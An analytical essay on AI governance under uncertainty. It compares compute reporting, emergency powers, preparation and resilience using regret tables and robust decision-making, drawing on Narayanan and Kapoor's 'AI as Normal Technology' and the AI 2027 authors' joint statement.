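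**Compute reports** have a much weaker case in either future. They would replace outside estimates of the industry's computing power with actual counts, which would be of some use to grid planners and economists. But grid companies already know about large data centres, because they have to connect them, and private researchers publish reasonable estimates. Confidentiality would also limit what could be published. If only two companies ran clusters of a certain size, publishing the total would let each work out the other's figure by subtracting its own.

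The cost is small, perhaps $10 million a year for the whole industry even if the Commerce Department's estimate was ten times too low. That is a reasonable price for insurance, but the statistics alone would probably not justify it.

**Emergency powers** are the measure most clearly not worth having if the risk proves low. If no catastrophe is coming, every order under a power designed for catastrophes is either a mistake or an abuse. Ordinary faults seldom need such a power, since a company whose model is leaking customers' data has its own reasons to switch it off. In the worked example, one mistaken order that did 5 units of harm would exceed the 3 units allowed for all preparation.

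Kapoor and Narayanan list three marks of an extraordinary intervention: it acts on harm that nobody has yet demonstrated, burdens people who are not directly responsible for the harm, and bypasses the normal process of government. The more of these marks an intervention has, the stronger the justification it needs. The order against Fable 5 arguably had all three. Kapoor and Narayanan also recall that the American government once restricted exports of encryption software and opened a criminal investigation of a programmer who had released some. Courts and later administrations undid most of this, and encryption became the basis of online banking.

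The exception is a statute that replaces the government's improvised powers with narrower ones. It would be worth having even if AI turned out to be harmless, but only because it would limit officials.

### Choosing without knowing the odds

Deciding how much insurance to buy normally requires a probability, and Narayanan and Kapoor argue that no one has a usable one for AI catastrophe. A car insurer can count past accidents, and a poker player can calculate the odds from the rules. Forecasters of AI catastrophe have no record of past cases and no reliable model, and their estimates often differ by orders of magnitude.

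Climate economists have a similar problem, since their models disagree and there is no accepted way to weight them. *Addressing Partial Identification in Climate Modeling and Policy Analysis* (Manski, Sanstad and DeCanio, 2021) therefore proposed a rule called minimax regret. Regret is the difference between how a policy turns out and how the best policy would have turned out in the same circumstances. The rule is to choose the policy whose largest possible regret is smallest. Under this rule, both needless action and needless delay count as failures. The IPCC similarly advised governments to compare the risks of acting too early with those of acting too late.

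This is the result for the worked example, assuming for now that a warning is certain to arrive.

| Policy | Loss if the risk is low | Loss if the risk is high | Regret if low | Regret if high | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 0 | 150 | 0 | 70 | 70 |
| Prepare | 3 | 83 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Restrict now | 80 | 80 | 80 | 0 | 80 |

If the risk is high, restricting now is best, with a loss of 80, and doing nothing has a regret of 70. If the risk is low, doing nothing is best, and restricting has a regret of 80. Preparing is never the best policy, but its regret is only 3 in either case.

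Manski (2026), in *Credible Climate Planning Under Uncertainty*, contrasts this rule with maximin, which ranks options only by their worst outcomes. Here a maximin planner would restrict now, because the worst loss from restricting is 80 and the worst loss from preparing is 83. The planner would give up 77 in a harmless world to save 3 in a dangerous one. Manski calls maximin extremely conservative, which seems right in this example.

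The table uses a favorable cost for an immediate restriction. It shows a government restricting today at a cost of 80, though an unprepared restriction cost 200 in the earlier example. If the cost were 200, the largest regret from restricting now would also be 200.

The calculation favours preparation even more because it assumes a warning. If a warning comes only half the time, a prepared government's expected loss in the high-risk case is 118 and its regret rises to 38, which is still the lowest of the three options. With no warning, its regret is 73, slightly worse than doing nothing. Preparing and doing nothing are equal when the chance of a warning is about 4 per cent.

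One reason to take the lower figures seriously comes from *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance* (Kolt, Shur-Ofry and Cohen, 2025), which argues that where harm can spread from one system to the next, an early response based on poor information may achieve more than a late one based on good information. The paper compares this to closing borders in a pandemic, which works best before anyone knows how bad the disease is. By the time officials were sure that a model was dangerous, it might be too late for a warning to help.

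The result also depends on which possibilities the table lists. The figure of 38 is an average over whether a warning arrives, so it relies on the probability of a warning, although the rule was supposed to avoid using probabilities. A stricter planner would list "high risk without a warning" as a third possibility. The largest regrets would then be 70 for doing nothing, 73 for preparing and 80 for restricting now, so doing nothing would be the best choice under the rule.

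Larger damage, by contrast, favors restricting now, which has the smallest maximum regret if a warning comes half the time and the damage is more than 234. Someone who expects human extinction can therefore use the same rule to argue for a halt, but so can someone who considers extinction extremely unlikely, as long as it is included among the possible outcomes. So the table proves little about AI. It does show that preparation is a sensible compromise between people who can't agree on the odds, if it stays cheap, a warning is reasonably likely and the possible damage is not enormous compared with the cost of restricting.

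A more robust method is to try a policy in many possible futures and look for the conditions in which it fails. *Supporting Climate-Related Decisions Under Uncertainty* (Lempert, 2025) describes a version called robust decision-making. In a small example, damage is 60, 150 or 1,500, and a warning comes never, half the time or always, which makes nine dangerous futures. In the four where damage is at least 150 and a warning comes at least half the time, preparation saves 32, 67, 707 and 1,417 compared with never restricting. The two largest savings shrink to 57 and 117 if an unprepared government would improvise a restriction for 200. In the other five futures, where the danger is too small to be worth restricting or no warning comes, and in the harmless future, preparation costs 3. The loss would be larger if officials misused the new powers more than the example assumes.

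### The case for resilience

Narayanan and Kapoor would object to the loss figures as much as to the odds. The table assumes that a restriction prevents the damage, but they think restrictions might make a catastrophe more likely. In the 2000s, computer worms spread widely because so many machines ran Microsoft Windows. If rules left the world with three or four approved AI models, a flaw in one could likewise affect every business that relied on it. With fewer companies, fewer researchers would also have the access they need for safety work.

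"AI as Normal Technology" compares AI to electricity and the internet, and argues that its effects will be large but gradual. It recommends resilience, which means acting before harm occurs to limit the damage when it does. For hacking, this means helping schools, hospitals and small agencies test their own defences, and paying people who find flaws in their systems. For biological weapons, it means checking orders for synthetic DNA and controlling dangerous materials, because an attacker needs the materials whether the instructions came from a chatbot or a library.

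Unlike any of the five candidates, resilience helps even without a warning. A better-defended hospital is safer even if nobody in government ever notices the danger. In the example, resilience lowers the damage, D, and leaves the cost of restricting unchanged. If it lowered D from 150 to 120, a capacity to restrict AI would save 40 instead of 70 after a warning, and its break-even chance of danger would rise from 4.3 to 7.5 per cent. If resilience brought the damage below 80, the cost of restricting, no sensible government would restrict at all. Spending on resilience therefore weakens the case for the hedge, which is a good outcome.

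Narayanan and Kapoor sort resilience measures into four groups and call three of them "no regret". These include transparency rules, technical expertise in government, early warning systems, reporting of harmful incidents and protection for whistleblowers. The fourth group is meant for a world in which AI is normal, and includes encouraging competition by releasing open models. They acknowledge that this could make a superintelligent system harder to control, and advise governments to proceed cautiously and be ready to change course. But a government can't recall model weights that thousands of people have already downloaded. Open release may well do more good than harm, but it fails the broader definition of no-regrets that the IPCC mentioned, because it can rule out a better outcome later.

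The argument that restriction is infeasible also seems too strong. It relies on the claim that AI has no physical bottleneck comparable to the enriched uranium that nuclear weapons need. This is mostly right for running an existing model, but training a new frontier model still takes a very large number of advanced chips, and most of the world's AI computing power is in one country.

The deeper disagreement is over how capable AI will become. In *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, the AI Futures Project, which also wrote the very rapid progress scenario *AI 2027*, replies that AI will probably start improving itself within two to ten years. The group expects the resulting systems to do most of what Narayanan and Kapoor consider impossible. Screening DNA orders would do little to protect against a system that could find a way around any defence people had thought of.

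The two camps nevertheless published a joint statement, *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, in Asterisk in November 2025. They agreed that frontier developers should have to disclose their safety measures, that independent auditors should examine models during and after training, and that whistleblowers and outside safety researchers need better legal protection. They also want governments to employ people who can follow what the industry is doing, and to watch for any company whose AI is improving rapidly in secret.

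Most of the measures in the statement also do well in the low-risk case. It leaves out chip tracking, licences and emergency powers, and compute reports are at most implied. The agreement is useful evidence because the signatories disagree about nearly everything that would make the measures valuable. It doesn't settle whether the benefits exceed the costs, since the statement gives no costs and nobody who opposes all new rules took part.

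In May 2026 Kapoor and Narayanan wrote that even the measures both camps support had led to no concrete federal action. They blame the way American government works, since a president can restrict a company with a single order, while resilience needs legislation, money and cooperation between many agencies.
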